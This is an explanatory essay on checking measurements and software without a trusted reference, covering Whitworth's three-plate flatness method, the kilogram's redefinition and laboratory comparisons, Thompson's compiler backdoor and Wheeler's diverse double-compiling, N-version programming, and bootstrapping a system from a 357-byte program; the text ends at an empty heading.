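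The English engineer Joseph Whitworth, following Henry Maudslay, solved the problem by working on three plates at once. Grace's Guide dates Whitworth's technique to the 1830s, but notes a claim that others already used three plates with a less accurate grinding method. Whitworth scraped the metal instead. A worker coats one plate with a thin layer of colour and rubs another against it. Whitworth suggested red ochre and oil for the colour in the 1840 paper that CircuitousRoot reproduces. The colour marks where the plates touch, and the worker scrapes those high spots down. The worker repeats this with every pair until each plate touches the other two all over.

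Let A, B and C be the heights of the three plates above a true plane at the points where they meet, with hollows counting as negative. Two plates fit when their heights cancel out, so three plates that fit in every pair must satisfy:

A + B = 0

B + C = 0

A + C = 0

The first equation alone allows A to be domed by 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and B to be hollow by 10. If a third plate, C, fits A, it must also be hollow by 10, but then B and C have a gap of 20 micrometres between their centres. In general, the first two equations give A = C. Putting that into the third gives 2A = 0, so A, B and C are all zero. *The testing of plane surfaces* describes working three plates together as the only way to originate a true plane.

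However, the equations don't account for the way a plate's left and right sides change places when someone turns it over to face another. This reversal matters for a twisted plate but not for a round dome. In *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, Ash demonstrates this with three square sheets of paper, each with its upper-left and lower-right corners marked high and the other two marked low. When any two sheets are laid side by side, the same way up, and closed like a book, every high corner meets a low one. Three plates with this saddle shape will therefore fit in every pair, although none of them is flat.

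If the plates always face each other in this way, the test will also miss any error that is the same on all three and reverses from high to low between mirror-image points on either side of the centre line. The simplest twisted example is a saddle. To expose it, the worker repeats the comparisons with one plate in each pair turned by 90 degrees, so that high corners meet high corners and the colour marks only part of the surface.

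A more complicated saddle does survive the quarter turn, although Ash couldn't find one and recalled a rough proof that none existed. Its height at a point (x, y) is proportional to xy(x² − y²), with x and y measured from the centre. Four high regions alternate with four low ones around the centre. A quarter turn moves each high region to where another high region was, so the plates still fit. Turning one plate by 45 degrees would bring high regions together and expose the error. Workers should therefore compare plates at several angles, and sliding them across one another also helps. For readers who think that three matching plates must be flat, CircuitousRoot recommends Wayne Moore's 1970 book *The Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy*.

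### Turning a straightedge over

A machine tool often has a table that moves along a track called a slideway. To check whether the slideway is straight, an engineer can attach a straightedge to the table and measure how far its edge moves towards or away from a fixed probe as the table travels. But the straightedge won't be perfectly straight. Seoul National University's *Straightness Measurement* gives a typical tolerance of a few micrometres per metre. If the probe shows a deviation of 5 micrometres, the engineer doesn't know how much of it comes from the machine.

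Kurfess (2002), in *Precision Manufacturing*, describes a solution that does not require a more accurate straightedge. The engineer records the probe's readings along the whole slideway, returns the table to its starting point and turns the straightedge over so that the same edge faces the opposite side. The engineer then moves the probe to that side and measures again.

Let S be the straightedge's error at one point, M the machine's error there, and I1 and I2 the probe's two readings:

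I1 = S + M

I2 = S − M

A bulge in the straightedge still points towards the probe after the engineer moves both to the other side. But the table still moves sideways in the same direction as before, so if it carried the edge towards the probe the first time, it now carries it away. Half the sum of the two readings is therefore the straightedge's error, S, and half their difference is the machine's error, M. If the readings are 5 and 1 micrometres, S is 3 micrometres and M is 2. Repeating the calculation at each point along the edge gives the shape of the straightedge and of the table's path.

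The engineer can't mount the straightedge exactly parallel to the table's movement, or at exactly the same distance from the probe both times, so each mounting adds a slope and a constant offset to the readings. The method in Seoul National University's notes is to fit a straight line to each set of readings and subtract it before combining the two sets. This leaves the deviations from straightness, which the engineer wants, but removes any information about the overall direction.

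At each point, the slideway must have the same error on both passes, so that the engineer can separate it from the straightedge's error. This is one of the two assumptions that Kurfess lists. The other is that the probe measures displacement accurately. The straightedge must also keep its shape when the engineer turns it over, and the probe must follow the same line along its edge.

The engineer can't tell from the calculation alone whether these conditions hold, because the two equations have a solution whatever the readings are. Suppose the machine's error grows from 2 to 3 micrometres before the second pass. The second reading will be 0 instead of 1, and the engineer will calculate that both errors are 2.5. A third pass in the first arrangement could reveal the change, since the reading would now be 6 instead of 5. It would not reveal a probe that always reads 10 percent too high. With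 that probe, the engineer would calculate errors of 3.3 and 2.2 every time, so the probe's accuracy has to be checked separately.

The same method works for rotating parts. To measure a spindle's wobble, an engineer can mount a ball on it and hold a probe against the ball as it turns. The ball isn't perfectly round, so the engineer moves both the ball and the probe to the opposite side and measures again. If the spindle runs on rollers or ball bearings, Kurfess says the engineer must first turn it back a full revolution so that the bearings repeat the same movements. Otherwise, the wobble might differ between the readings. The result applies only to the range of rotation measured, so someone who needs more than one revolution has to test all of them.

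*Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys many other ways of measuring parts accurately without an externally calibrated object. These methods are especially good for finding errors of shape. A perfectly flat plate has no bumps or hollows, and a perfectly straight edge has no bends, so we know from geometry that the correct value for these errors is zero. But plates of any size can be perfectly flat, so an engineer who wants to know how wide they are still needs a standard of length.

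## Replacing a measurement standard in stages: the kilogram

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps at Sèvres, near Paris. Since 20 May 2019, it has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Before replacing the cylinder, metrologists used it to test the new methods, and they still don't let any laboratory rely on its own new method alone.

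### A cylinder that could not be wrong

If dirt had settled on the prototype, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram, and the mass of everything else in kilograms would have decreased slightly. Williams describes the same infallibility by definition for thermometers.

People could still compare the prototype with its six official copies. In two rounds of comparison, the second ending in the early 1990s, the copies tended to gain mass relative to the prototype. Weighing them against each other gives only the difference in mass, so it couldn't show whether the copies had become heavier or the prototype lighter, though under the definition the copies had changed.

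To protect the prototype, BIPM left it unused for up to 50 years at a time and did its everyday calibrations with other cylinders, called working standards. When BIPM used the prototype again in 2014, the official copies had changed by an average of only 1 microgram (µg, a billionth of a kilogram) since the previous round. But the working standards had lost mass without anyone noticing, so the unit that BIPM had been passing on through its calibrations was off by 35 µg. *A summary of the Planck constant measurements using a watt balance* (2015) explains that BIPM certificates issued after 2000 needed correcting, which largely undid a change that the United States had made to its mass scale in 2010.

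### Two ways to get a mass from a constant

A Kibble balance, formerly called a watt balance, compares the weight of an object with the force on a coil of wire in a magnetic field. The operator first passes a current I through the coil and adjusts it until the magnetic force supports the object:

mg = BLI

Here m is the object's mass, g the local acceleration due to gravity, B the strength of the field and L the length of the wire. B and L are hard to measure accurately, so the operator switches off the current, moves the coil through the same field at speed v and measures the voltage U that this produces:

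U = BLv

Dividing one equation by the other removes BL, much as turning over a straightedge removes its error:

m = UI ÷ (gv)

The Planck constant, h, enters through the electrical measurements. One quantum device produces voltages in known multiples of h/2e times a frequency, where e is the charge of an electron. The resistance of another is a known fraction of h/e². Since a current is a voltage divided by a resistance, UI contains (h/2e) × (h/2e) ÷ (h/e²), which is h/4. The electron's charge cancels, leaving h, frequencies and whole numbers.

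BL has to be the same in both steps. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looked for anything that might change it, such as the weighing current disturbing the magnet. They made over 10,000 weighings of masses from 0.5 to 2 kilograms and reached an uncertainty of 13 parts in a billion, according to *Measurement of the Planck constant* (2017).

The other method counts atoms. Specialists grow a single crystal of nearly pure silicon-28 and polish it into an almost perfect sphere about 94 millimetres across. They measure its volume, V, with lasers. They use X-rays to measure a, the width of the small cube that repeats throughout the crystal. Each cube contains eight atoms, so the number of atoms is:

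N = 8V ÷ a³

A one-kilogram silicon sphere contains about 2.15 × 10²⁵ atoms. Researchers calculate the mass of the crystal by multiplying this number by the mass of one silicon atom, which physicists know in terms of the Planck constant, h, to better than one part in a billion. They then correct for missing atoms, impurities and the thin layers of oxide and other material on the surface.

In 2012, Canadian researchers remeasured the isotope mixture of silicon that an international team had already used. *Progress on accurate measurement of the Planck constant* (2014) reports that this correction raised the resulting value of h by 62 parts in a billion, equivalent to 62 µg in a kilogram.

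These methods are good checks on each other because they have different sources of error, such as a tilted coil in one and an unnoticed layer of oxide on the sphere in the other. Before 2019, however, they were not completely independent, because laboratories ran both in reverse, starting with a mass they knew from the prototype and solving for h. An error in their link to the prototype, such as BIPM's 35 µg, could therefore have shifted both results in the same direction.

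### The conditions for the change

BIPM's Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM) set conditions in advance. CCM (2010) required at least three independent experiments, including both methods, with uncertainties of no more than 50 parts in a billion. At least one had to reach 20 parts in a billion, and the results had to be consistent at the 95 percent confidence level. CCM (2013) kept the numerical limits and the consistency requirement but dropped the specified confidence level. It added that the masses used in the experiments must have been compared as directly as possible with the prototype, and that laboratories must have validated the procedures for passing on the new unit.

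Getting the measurements to agree was the difficult part. *Model uncertainty and reference value of the Planck constant* (2016) analysed them with two statistical models and found them inconsistent under both. In a trial the same year, the four laboratories with the smallest uncertainties agreed very well on the masses they assigned to objects, but new measurements of the Planck constant in 2017 diverged again.

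CCM (2017) declared that the conditions for redefining the kilogram had been met and recommended going ahead. Its restatement of the first condition omits the word "consistent", and the same document reports that the most recent results failed the standard test of consistency. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, then had eight results to combine. Two of the most precise differed by four times their combined uncertainty. *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition* (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022) estimates that if laboratories had used these experiments to make their own kilogram standards, the standards would have differed by up to 70 µg.

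CODATA multiplied every laboratory's uncertainty by 1.7, which was enough to make the differences between their results acceptable. According to the minutes on BIPM's website, this raised the uncertainty of the combined value from 6 to 10 parts in a billion. Even then, five results had uncertainties within the limit of 50 parts in a billion, and two were within the limit of 20.

The laboratories had met the limits on uncertainty but not the original requirement for agreement. Relaxing a condition after seeing the data is bad practice because it defeats the purpose of setting the condition early. In CCM's favour, it disclosed the failure and restricted how laboratories could use the new definition until their results agreed. CODATA's value for h also matched the prototype, so the new definition caused no sudden change in the kilogram.

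### How uncertainty builds up along a chain

Once h had a fixed value, it had no uncertainty. Its previous uncertainty of 10 parts in a billion now applied to the prototype, whose mass was still one kilogram but was uncertain by 10 µg. During Phase 1 of the transition, laboratories continued to trace their masses to the prototype, so they had to add this new uncertainty to that of every other link in the chain.

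If the errors in the links are independent, they will sometimes partly cancel, so metrologists add the squares of the uncertainties and take the square root. For links of 10, 20 and 50 µg:

√(10² + 20² + 50²) = √3,000 ≈ 55 µg

The weakest link contributes most of the total uncertainty. Eliminating the 10 µg link would reduce the total only to about 54 µg, while halving the 50 µg link would reduce it to about 34 µg. The formula doesn't apply if the errors share a cause. If all three errors were always in the same direction, the total would be 80 µg.

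Under the rules in CCM (2019), a laboratory whose BIPM certificate gave an uncertainty of 3.5 µg had to combine it with the new 10 µg uncertainty, for a total of 10.6 µg. The figure rose because the prototype's mass had previously been treated as exact, not because the laboratory's national standard had got worse.

### Checks among equals

Any country with a suitable experiment can now produce its own kilogram, so no single laboratory's kilogram is the final authority. Laboratories check their results against one another in key comparisons. *Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026) describes the latest comparison, in which six laboratories used Kibble balances, one used a closely related joule balance and three used silicon spheres.

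Each laboratory used its experiment to assign a mass to one or two objects of about a kilogram, then sent them to BIPM. In late winter and spring 2025, BIPM weighed them all against a single cylinder called A0. Suppose one laboratory's figure for its object is 100 µg higher than another's, but BIPM finds the object only 60 µg heavier. The two laboratories' kilograms then differ by 40 µg. An error in BIPM's value for A0 would affect both weighings equally and cancel out, so the comparison works even if that value is wrong, as long as A0 is stable.

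BIPM checked the stability of A0 with a stack of eight disks that weighs about the same but has 3.6 times the surface area. If both collect contamination at the same rate per unit area, the stack should gain 3.6 µg for every 1 µg that A0 gains, and the difference between them should change by 2.6 µg. Over about a month in vacuum, the difference changed by 2.4 µg, which implies that A0 gained about 0.9 µg.

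The laboratories also weighed their objects before sending them and after their return. Fifteen of the 18 had changed by no more than 10 µg. Even so, one of two objects from China's metrology institute gave a result that differed from the other's by 195 µg. Nobody found a clear cause, and the institute agreed to withdraw the object. If the institute had sent only that object, the other laboratories could not have told whether the object or the balance was at fault.

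BIPM then calculated a reference value, an average that gives more weight to results with smaller uncertainties. Halving the stated uncertainty quadruples a result's weight, so a laboratory that understated its uncertainty could distort the average. To take part, each laboratory had to have published a peer-reviewed account of its experiment with a detailed list of its uncertainties.

To test whether the results agreed, BIPM divided each laboratory's distance from the reference value by its uncertainty, squared the answers and added them up. The total was 5.5, far below the limit of 16.9. Results can pass this test even when the best experiments disagree, because results with large uncertainties add little to the total. This happened in 2019 with the two results that had the smallest uncertainties, from Canada and Germany.

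In the next comparison, in 2021, those two laboratories were 50 µg apart, with a combined uncertainty of 18 µg. In the latest one they were 28 µg apart, with the same uncertainty. CCM had asked laboratories in 2023 to investigate their disagreements, and the German institute, PTB, found that a fault in how it analysed X-ray measurements had led it to underestimate the oxygen on its spheres' surfaces. Correcting this added about 14 µg to the calculated mass of the surface layers. Stock and colleagues report that the same fault had affected PTB's results in 2019 and 2021. Canada's result still differs from the reference value by slightly more than its 95 percent range allows, although one such result among ten is not surprising.

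Key comparisons are much worse at finding a fault that laboratories share. All the sphere experiments rely on a single measurement of the crystal's lattice spacing, made at Italy's metrology institute. Because the formula cubes that spacing, an error of 10 parts in a billion would shift the calculated mass of every sphere by about 30 µg. In CCM's *Report of the 20th meeting* (2025), Stuart Davidson, who chairs its working group on mass, calls this measurement a potential single point of failure. The Taiwanese laboratory also relied on PTB for other values, including the volume of its sphere's core, so the agreement between the two laboratories is weak evidence that either is right. The Kibble balances don't use the crystal, so they are the best protection against such an error.

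### The consensus value and the present phase

Phase 2 began in February 2021. Even laboratories with their own experiments now have to pass on a consensus value, which CCM calculates by averaging the reference values from the last three comparisons. It expresses the result as a new mass for the old prototype:

| From | Basis | Mass of the prototype | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | Prototype | 1 kg | 10 µg |
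| 1 February 2021 | Consensus value | 1 kg − 2 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | Consensus value | 1 kg − 7 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | Consensus value | 1 kg − 12 µg | 20 µg |

*Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) gives the three latest reference values as 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 µg below the mass scale based on the prototype. The experimental results have moved closer to the prototype's scale, but the consensus value has moved away from it because the 2016 trial, whose result was 12 µg above that scale, dropped out of the average. The new average was 14.9 µg below the scale, but CCM can limit each change to 5 µg to keep the world's mass scale steady, so it set the consensus value at 12 µg below.

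CCM chose the uncertainty of 20 µg instead of calculating it. The statistical uncertainty of the average is only 4.7 µg, but that figure would be misleading if the experiments shared an undetected fault. According to CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), 20 µg is typical of a mature experiment and large enough to bring the most accurate ones into agreement. Because the experiments disagree, the best laboratories must use a larger uncertainty than their own experiments give. Canada's uncertainty for its own experiment is about 12 µg, but it has to use 20 µg when it calibrates masses for others.

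In Phase 3, laboratories could rely on their own experiments. Before Phase 3 begins, CCM requires at least five experiments with uncertainties of no more than 40 µg, including three with uncertainties of no more than 20 µg. The experiments must include both methods and agree with the reference value in two comparisons in a row, and the consensus value must be within 5 µg of the latest reference value. At CCM's 2025 meeting, Davidson agreed that at least one more comparison would probably be needed. The next is due in 2027, so Phase 2 continues. Laboratories that move to Phase 3 will still have to take part in comparisons, since an experiment that agreed with the others in 2027 could drift away from them later.

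## Checking a compiler with a second, unrelated compiler

People who check compilers have to look for faults that somebody may have planted and hidden, as well as the kind of honest mistakes that laboratories look for when they compare their kilograms. One defence is to use a second compiler, but two good compilers almost never produce the same file from the same source code, so simply comparing their output doesn't work.

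A compiler turns source code into an executable, a file of machine instructions. The compiler is an executable too, so somebody had to compile its source. Developers often use an earlier version of the compiler for this, as Rust's do, and may then compile the same source again with the new version. Each version tends to produce faster programs than the one before, so the second compilation makes the compiler faster.

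### How a fault can outlive its source code

When developers build a compiler with its predecessor, the executable can contain information that appears nowhere in its source. Thompson showed this with a harmless example from the C language. C programmers write \n for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler has to replace it with that character's number. The compiler's source has only a rule that \n should produce \n, and the older compiler fills in the number when it translates this rule.

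Suppose the developers want to add \v, which stands for a vertical tab. They can't write the same kind of rule at first, because the existing compiler would reject \v. Instead, they write the tab's number, 11, in the source, compile it and install the result. The new compiler accepts \v, so they can now replace the 11 in the source with \v and compile again. Every later version will turn \v into 11, although the source no longer mentions 11.

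Thompson's altered compiler, which added a secret password to the Unix login program, passed on its alterations in the same way. It needed a complete copy of the alterations to put them back whenever it compiled its own clean source, so Thompson based them on a self-reproducing program, which prints its own source.

Thompson had read of the possibility in a US Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system, but could no longer identify the document. It was Karger and Schell's *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). They noted that recompiling a system removes any trap door (a hidden way in) from its executable code, unless the attacker has put the trap door in the compiler. Multics's PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I, so a trap door there could survive even when the compiler was recompiled. The report gave this idea only a few lines, according to Multicians,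 a website on the system's history.

Thompson tried his version on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust*, a mistake of Thompson's made the compiler one byte longer each time anyone recompiled it. The group noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying part broke, though Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found. A more careful attacker would not have left that clue. Attackers have since tampered with real programming tools. In 2015, a counterfeit copy of Apple's Xcode software put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps.

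### Compiling twice

Compiling the suspect compiler's source with another compiler and comparing the two executables is not enough to reveal tampering. The executables will differ even if neither compiler has been tampered with, because compilers translate the same instruction differently. A computer can immediately check whether two files are identical, but working out whether two different executables do the same thing is extremely hard.

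In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested a way round this in a short online post. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, worked out the method and tested it. The tester needs the suspect compiler and its source, the source of its parent (the compiler that built it), and a second compiler. The steps are:

1. Compile the parent's source with the second compiler. The result is called stage 1.
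2. Use stage 1 to compile the suspect compiler's source. The result is called stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If c(s, X) is the executable that compiler X produces from source s, the test is whether:

c(suspect's source, c(parent's source, second compiler)) = suspect compiler

If the developers used the new version to compile its own source, the parent and the suspect have the same source, and the tester compiles it twice.

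The extra step works because stage 1 and the real parent are translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way even though they are different files. Wheeler gives the example of a short C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both executables will print 4. A compiler's output is another executable, so stage 1 and the real parent should produce identical files when they compile the same source.

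For instance, the parent's source might contain a rule to replace x × 2 with x + x. The second compiler may translate this rule into slow instructions, but stage 1 will still apply it and write x + x in the same places as the real parent would.

Now suppose that the suspect compiler contains Thompson's alterations. They aren't in the source, so an honest second compiler produces a clean stage 1, and stage 1 produces a clean stage 2. The suspect compiler doesn't match. If every other condition of the test holds, the possibilities are:

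| Suspect compiler | Second compiler's effect on this source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Match |
| Altered | None | Mismatch |
| Clean | Inserts alterations | Mismatch |
| Altered | Inserts different alterations | Mismatch |
| Altered | Inserts the same alterations | Match |

A match shows that the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source. The match doesn't show that the source is harmless, but programmers can now check that by reading it.

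Testers also have to read the parent compiler's source. An attacker could add malicious code to the source of version 2, use version 2 as the parent to build version 3, and leave the code out of version 3's source. If the tester compiled version 2's source to make stage 1, stage 1 would contain the malicious code too, and the outputs would match. Wheeler calls an attack that appears in the source of only some versions a "pop-up" attack. He says the safest defence is to repeat the test on every release before anyone uses it as a compiler.

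A mismatch shows only that at least one of the test's assumptions was false. Somebody may have tampered with the compiler, but a bug or an unrecorded build setting could also be responsible. A match is strong evidence against a planted fault, because an altered compiler would seldom produce a match. Unaltered compilers often produce mismatches, so a mismatch is much weaker evidence of tampering.

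### What the method assumes

Wheeler used an automatic theorem prover to show that, under five assumptions, a match means the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. He also proved that an untampered compiler will match under nine assumptions, some of which also appear in the first proof. Without the second proof, a tester wouldn't know whether any compiler could pass the test. The tester still has to check that the assumptions hold in a particular case, because the proofs can't establish that.

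The parent compiler must be deterministic, which means it always produces the same output from the same input. If it writes the time of compilation into the file, two builds will differ, but the tester can usually avoid this by comparing files in a format without timestamps. The second compiler doesn't have to be deterministic, as long as every stage 1 it produces behaves the same way.

The tester also needs the right source code for both the suspect compiler and its parent, along with every setting that affected the output. Wheeler recommends first trying to rebuild the suspect compiler by its original process. If the result differs from the suspect compiler, the tester is missing some information. An altered compiler can pass this check, so the check only establishes whether the main comparison is worth making.

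The second compiler must translate the parent's source correctly and must not contain the same planted fault as the suspect. Wheeler calls it the "trusted" compiler, but it doesn't need to be perfect. It can be slow, produce code for a different type of processor and be unable to compile any other program. It can even be malicious, as long as that doesn't affect the test. A bug that changes how stage 1 behaves will probably cause a mismatch, so an imperfect second compiler is much more likely to cause a false alarm than to let a planted fault through.

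The second compiler may be too slow or too limited to use for everything, and relying on it that way would make all programs depend on it alone. When people use it to check the first compiler instead, an attacker has to corrupt both.

### TinyCC, Lisp and GCC

Wheeler first tried the method on TinyCC, a small C compiler, with GCC as the second compiler. The outputs didn't match, and he traced this to two causes, neither malicious. One was a bug that made TinyCC mistranslate part of its own source, a check for numbers small enough to fit in a shorter form of certain instructions. As a result, TinyCC compiled by GCC used the short form, which took three bytes in Wheeler's example, while TinyCC compiled by itself used a six-byte form with the same effect.

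TinyCC also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without setting the last two bytes, so their values varied with the environment. After Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, the outputs were identical. He then used this verified version to check the original TinyCC.

To test whether the method detects an attack, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers by the researcher Goerigk, one of which contained an attack like Thompson's. Both compiled a factorial program correctly, and both could reproduce themselves from the clean source, so the corrupted one would have passed the usual self-test. Wheeler used another Lisp system, GNU Clisp, as the second compiler. Stage 2 matched the clean compiler but not the corrupted one, and the differences included special code for a login program, which no compiler should need. This is the most direct evidence that the method catches planted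 faults, although nobody had designed this attack to evade the method.

Wheeler used GCC to test whether the method worked at scale. He wanted to check the copy that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but its developers hadn't recorded enough information to rebuild that copy. So he built GCC 3.0.4 himself instead and used Intel's C compiler as the second compiler. He chose such an old version partly because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile three newer ones.

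At first, the outputs didn't match here either. GCC includes the name of its working folder in the finished program, so the folder name had to be the same in both builds. After a long search, Wheeler also found that GCC's build process reused one of its libraries instead of recompiling it, contrary to GCC's instructions, so the resulting compiler contained code produced by two different compilers. Once he forced the process to rebuild the library, the outputs were identical.

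The GCC test shows the method can work on a large, widely used compiler. But Wheeler had built the suspect compiler himself, so the match is no evidence about the copies other people were using. He also left the assembler, the linker (which joins pieces of a program together) and the operating system out of the test.

Other programmers have since applied the method to GNU Mes, a small C compiler for rebuilding a system from source. They compiled it on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC, and later with TinyCC, and got identical results. Wheeler points out that this adds only limited confidence, because the three GCC builds used versions of one compiler and the operating systems shared many components.

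### Has the trust only moved?

Jeremiah Orians objected in a 2023 mailing-list discussion, *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, that double-compiling works only with a trusted compiler or with two compilers that have no compromise in common. He argued that a tester who can't prove either condition has not helped to solve the problem. He preferred to build a trusted set of compilers up from a very small starting program.

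Paul Jakma had made a similar argument in *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"*, a 2013 exchange on the news site LWN. He thought that Wheeler had replaced trust in one compiler with trust in several, plus an assumption that nobody had corrupted them together. Few people work on widely used compilers, and Jakma suspected that they often move between projects. A developer might also try out a rival compiler and infect their own with it. Jakma considered the method very useful but objected to the word "Fully" in Wheeler's title, because users still had to trust software they hadn't written, which he took to be Thompson's point.

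Wheeler replied that an attacker must now corrupt every compiler in the test in the same way. The attacker usually doesn't know which compilers those will be, because the tester can choose them after the attack or write one privately. Writing one is easier than it sounds, since it has to compile only one program. Wheeler compared the method to hiring outside auditors to check a company's accounts. The auditors could take part in a fraud, but there are well-known ways to make that difficult. He told Orians that their methods support each other, since a compiler built up from a small starting program would be an excellent second compiler.

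Orians and Jakma are right that the method still needs a trust anchor. But the tester only has to assume that the second compiler doesn't contain the same planted fault, which is a weaker assumption than that it contains none. A match is stronger evidence when a shared fault is less likely. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that somebody has altered the suspect compiler, and that a clean one always matches. If an altered compiler has a 2 percent chance of matching, a match reduces the probability of tampering from 1 percent to 0.02 percent. If the same people had access to both compilers and an altered one has a 50 percent chance of matching, a match reduces the probability only to 0.5 percent.

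Jakma also suggested that an attacker could disguise a planted fault as an ordinary bug like the ones in TinyCC. Wheeler called this "exactly backwards", because the method is sensitive enough to detect both. It does detect both, but somebody still has to work out what caused the mismatch, and a tester who has seen many harmless mismatches might assume a malicious one is harmless too. The best protection is to withhold approval until the cause is fixed and the outputs match exactly, as Wheeler did.

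The systems the compilers run on may also be untrustworthy. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) reports that when Wheeler announced his dissertation, Gadi Evron remarked that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler's answer was to treat more of the system, such as the operating system, as part of the compiler and test that too, which requires its source code. Extending the method to hardware is much harder, because nobody has an easy way to check that two chips are identical, and manufacturers often keep their exact designs secret.

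### Programs that fail together

Jakma's doubts about independence concern deliberate tampering. Accidental faults can also coincide, even when the programmers have never spoken. This is a problem for N-version programming, in which several people each write a program to the same specification, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The calculations behind the method usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

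Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program.

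Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on about 126 cases if the failures were independent. Three or more would have failed together on less than one case, but they did so on 704. On two cases, eight programs failed.

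About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the students' mathematics, not on the specification. Students at both universities made the same kinds of error, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

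The experiment used one problem and short programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not apply to other programs. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently when software must almost never fail. The question has returned now that AI models can write extra versions cheaply. In the 2026 discussion *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, engineers disagree about whether those versions will have the same defects.

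These results weaken double-compiling as a test for ordinary bugs. If two compilers mistranslate a difficult part of the source in the same way, the outputs will match and the tester will miss the mistake. The results matter much less for planted faults, because two programmers might forget the same rule of geometry, but they won't both accidentally write code that finds the login program, adds a password and copies itself into the next compiler. Wheeler also points out that Knight and Leveson's programs had to agree on a million inputs, whereas double-compiling depends only on how the compilers handle the particular source code in the test.

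An attacker could still put the same fault in both compilers, so the tester should choose a second one that would have been hard to corrupt in the same way. Wheeler recommends a compiler that shares no source code with the suspect one and was never compiled with it. An old compiler from protected original copies is especially good, because an attacker would have had to plan for a program that did not yet exist.

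## Starting from a core small enough to check by hand

Double-compiling checks one compiler against another. Jeremiah Orians preferred to build a compiler in many small steps, starting from a program short enough for a person to check every byte. Logicians use a similar idea in programs that check mathematical proofs. A proof may run to millions of lines, but if a few hundred lines of code check all of it, that code is most of what people have to trust.

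### From 357 bytes to GCC

Building a Linux system from source code requires some existing executables, such as a compiler and the basic commands for running it. Guix, a project that builds and distributes free software, used to start from about 250 megabytes of them. According to Guix's manual, nobody could realistically inspect that much machine code. Debian's *BOOTSTRAP* compares the usual practice of starting from existing executables to a yogurt recipe that starts by adding yogurt to milk.

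Guix's developers first replaced GCC and two related packages with much smaller tools, which Guix said removed about half of the total. In 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that more than 22,000 packages were now built starting from a 357-byte program.

That program, hex0, turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and ignores comments. One line of its own source contains the digits 58 and a comment explaining that this is the instruction POP_EAX, which here gets the number of arguments. For this line, hex0 writes the byte 58. A person can therefore compare the program's 357 bytes with the digits in its source, one pair at a time. The GNU manual says that readers may struggle to understand what the program does but should still be able to check that the codes match the source.

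In *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, Faase describes an independent way to check hex0. Faase generated a program to do the same job in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. Given hex0's source, the program produced a file identical to hex0.

From there, the main steps on an ordinary PC are:

1. hex0 builds hex1 and then hex2, which let programmers label a place in a program instead of working out its address by hand.
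2. hex2 builds M0, which lets them write names for instructions instead of numbers.
3. M0 builds a very limited C compiler, which leads to a better one called M2-Planet.
4. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs programs in the language Scheme, including another C compiler, MesCC.
5. MesCC compiles a modified version of TinyCC, the small compiler that Wheeler tested.
6. TinyCC makes it possible to build GCC 2.95.3, and further steps lead to GCC 4.9.4.

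Each compiler only has to handle enough of the language to compile the next one. The chain goes through very old software because newer versions are harder to start from. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and building the GNU C library has required Python since 2018. GCC 2.95.3 can't produce code for RISC-V, a newer type of processor, and the first version that can requires a C++ compiler to build, so the developers had to add RISC-V support to an older GCC themselves.

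Štikonas, Dersey and fosslinux (2021) set out in *live-bootstrap* to automate a similar chain all the way to a working operating system. Their chain now reaches a complete GCC and Linux. It has grown to 181 steps, and the first 19 alone run more than 700 programs. The live-bootstrap instructions still describe as unsolved the need for another computer system to prepare the files before the process can start.

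### What people still have to trust

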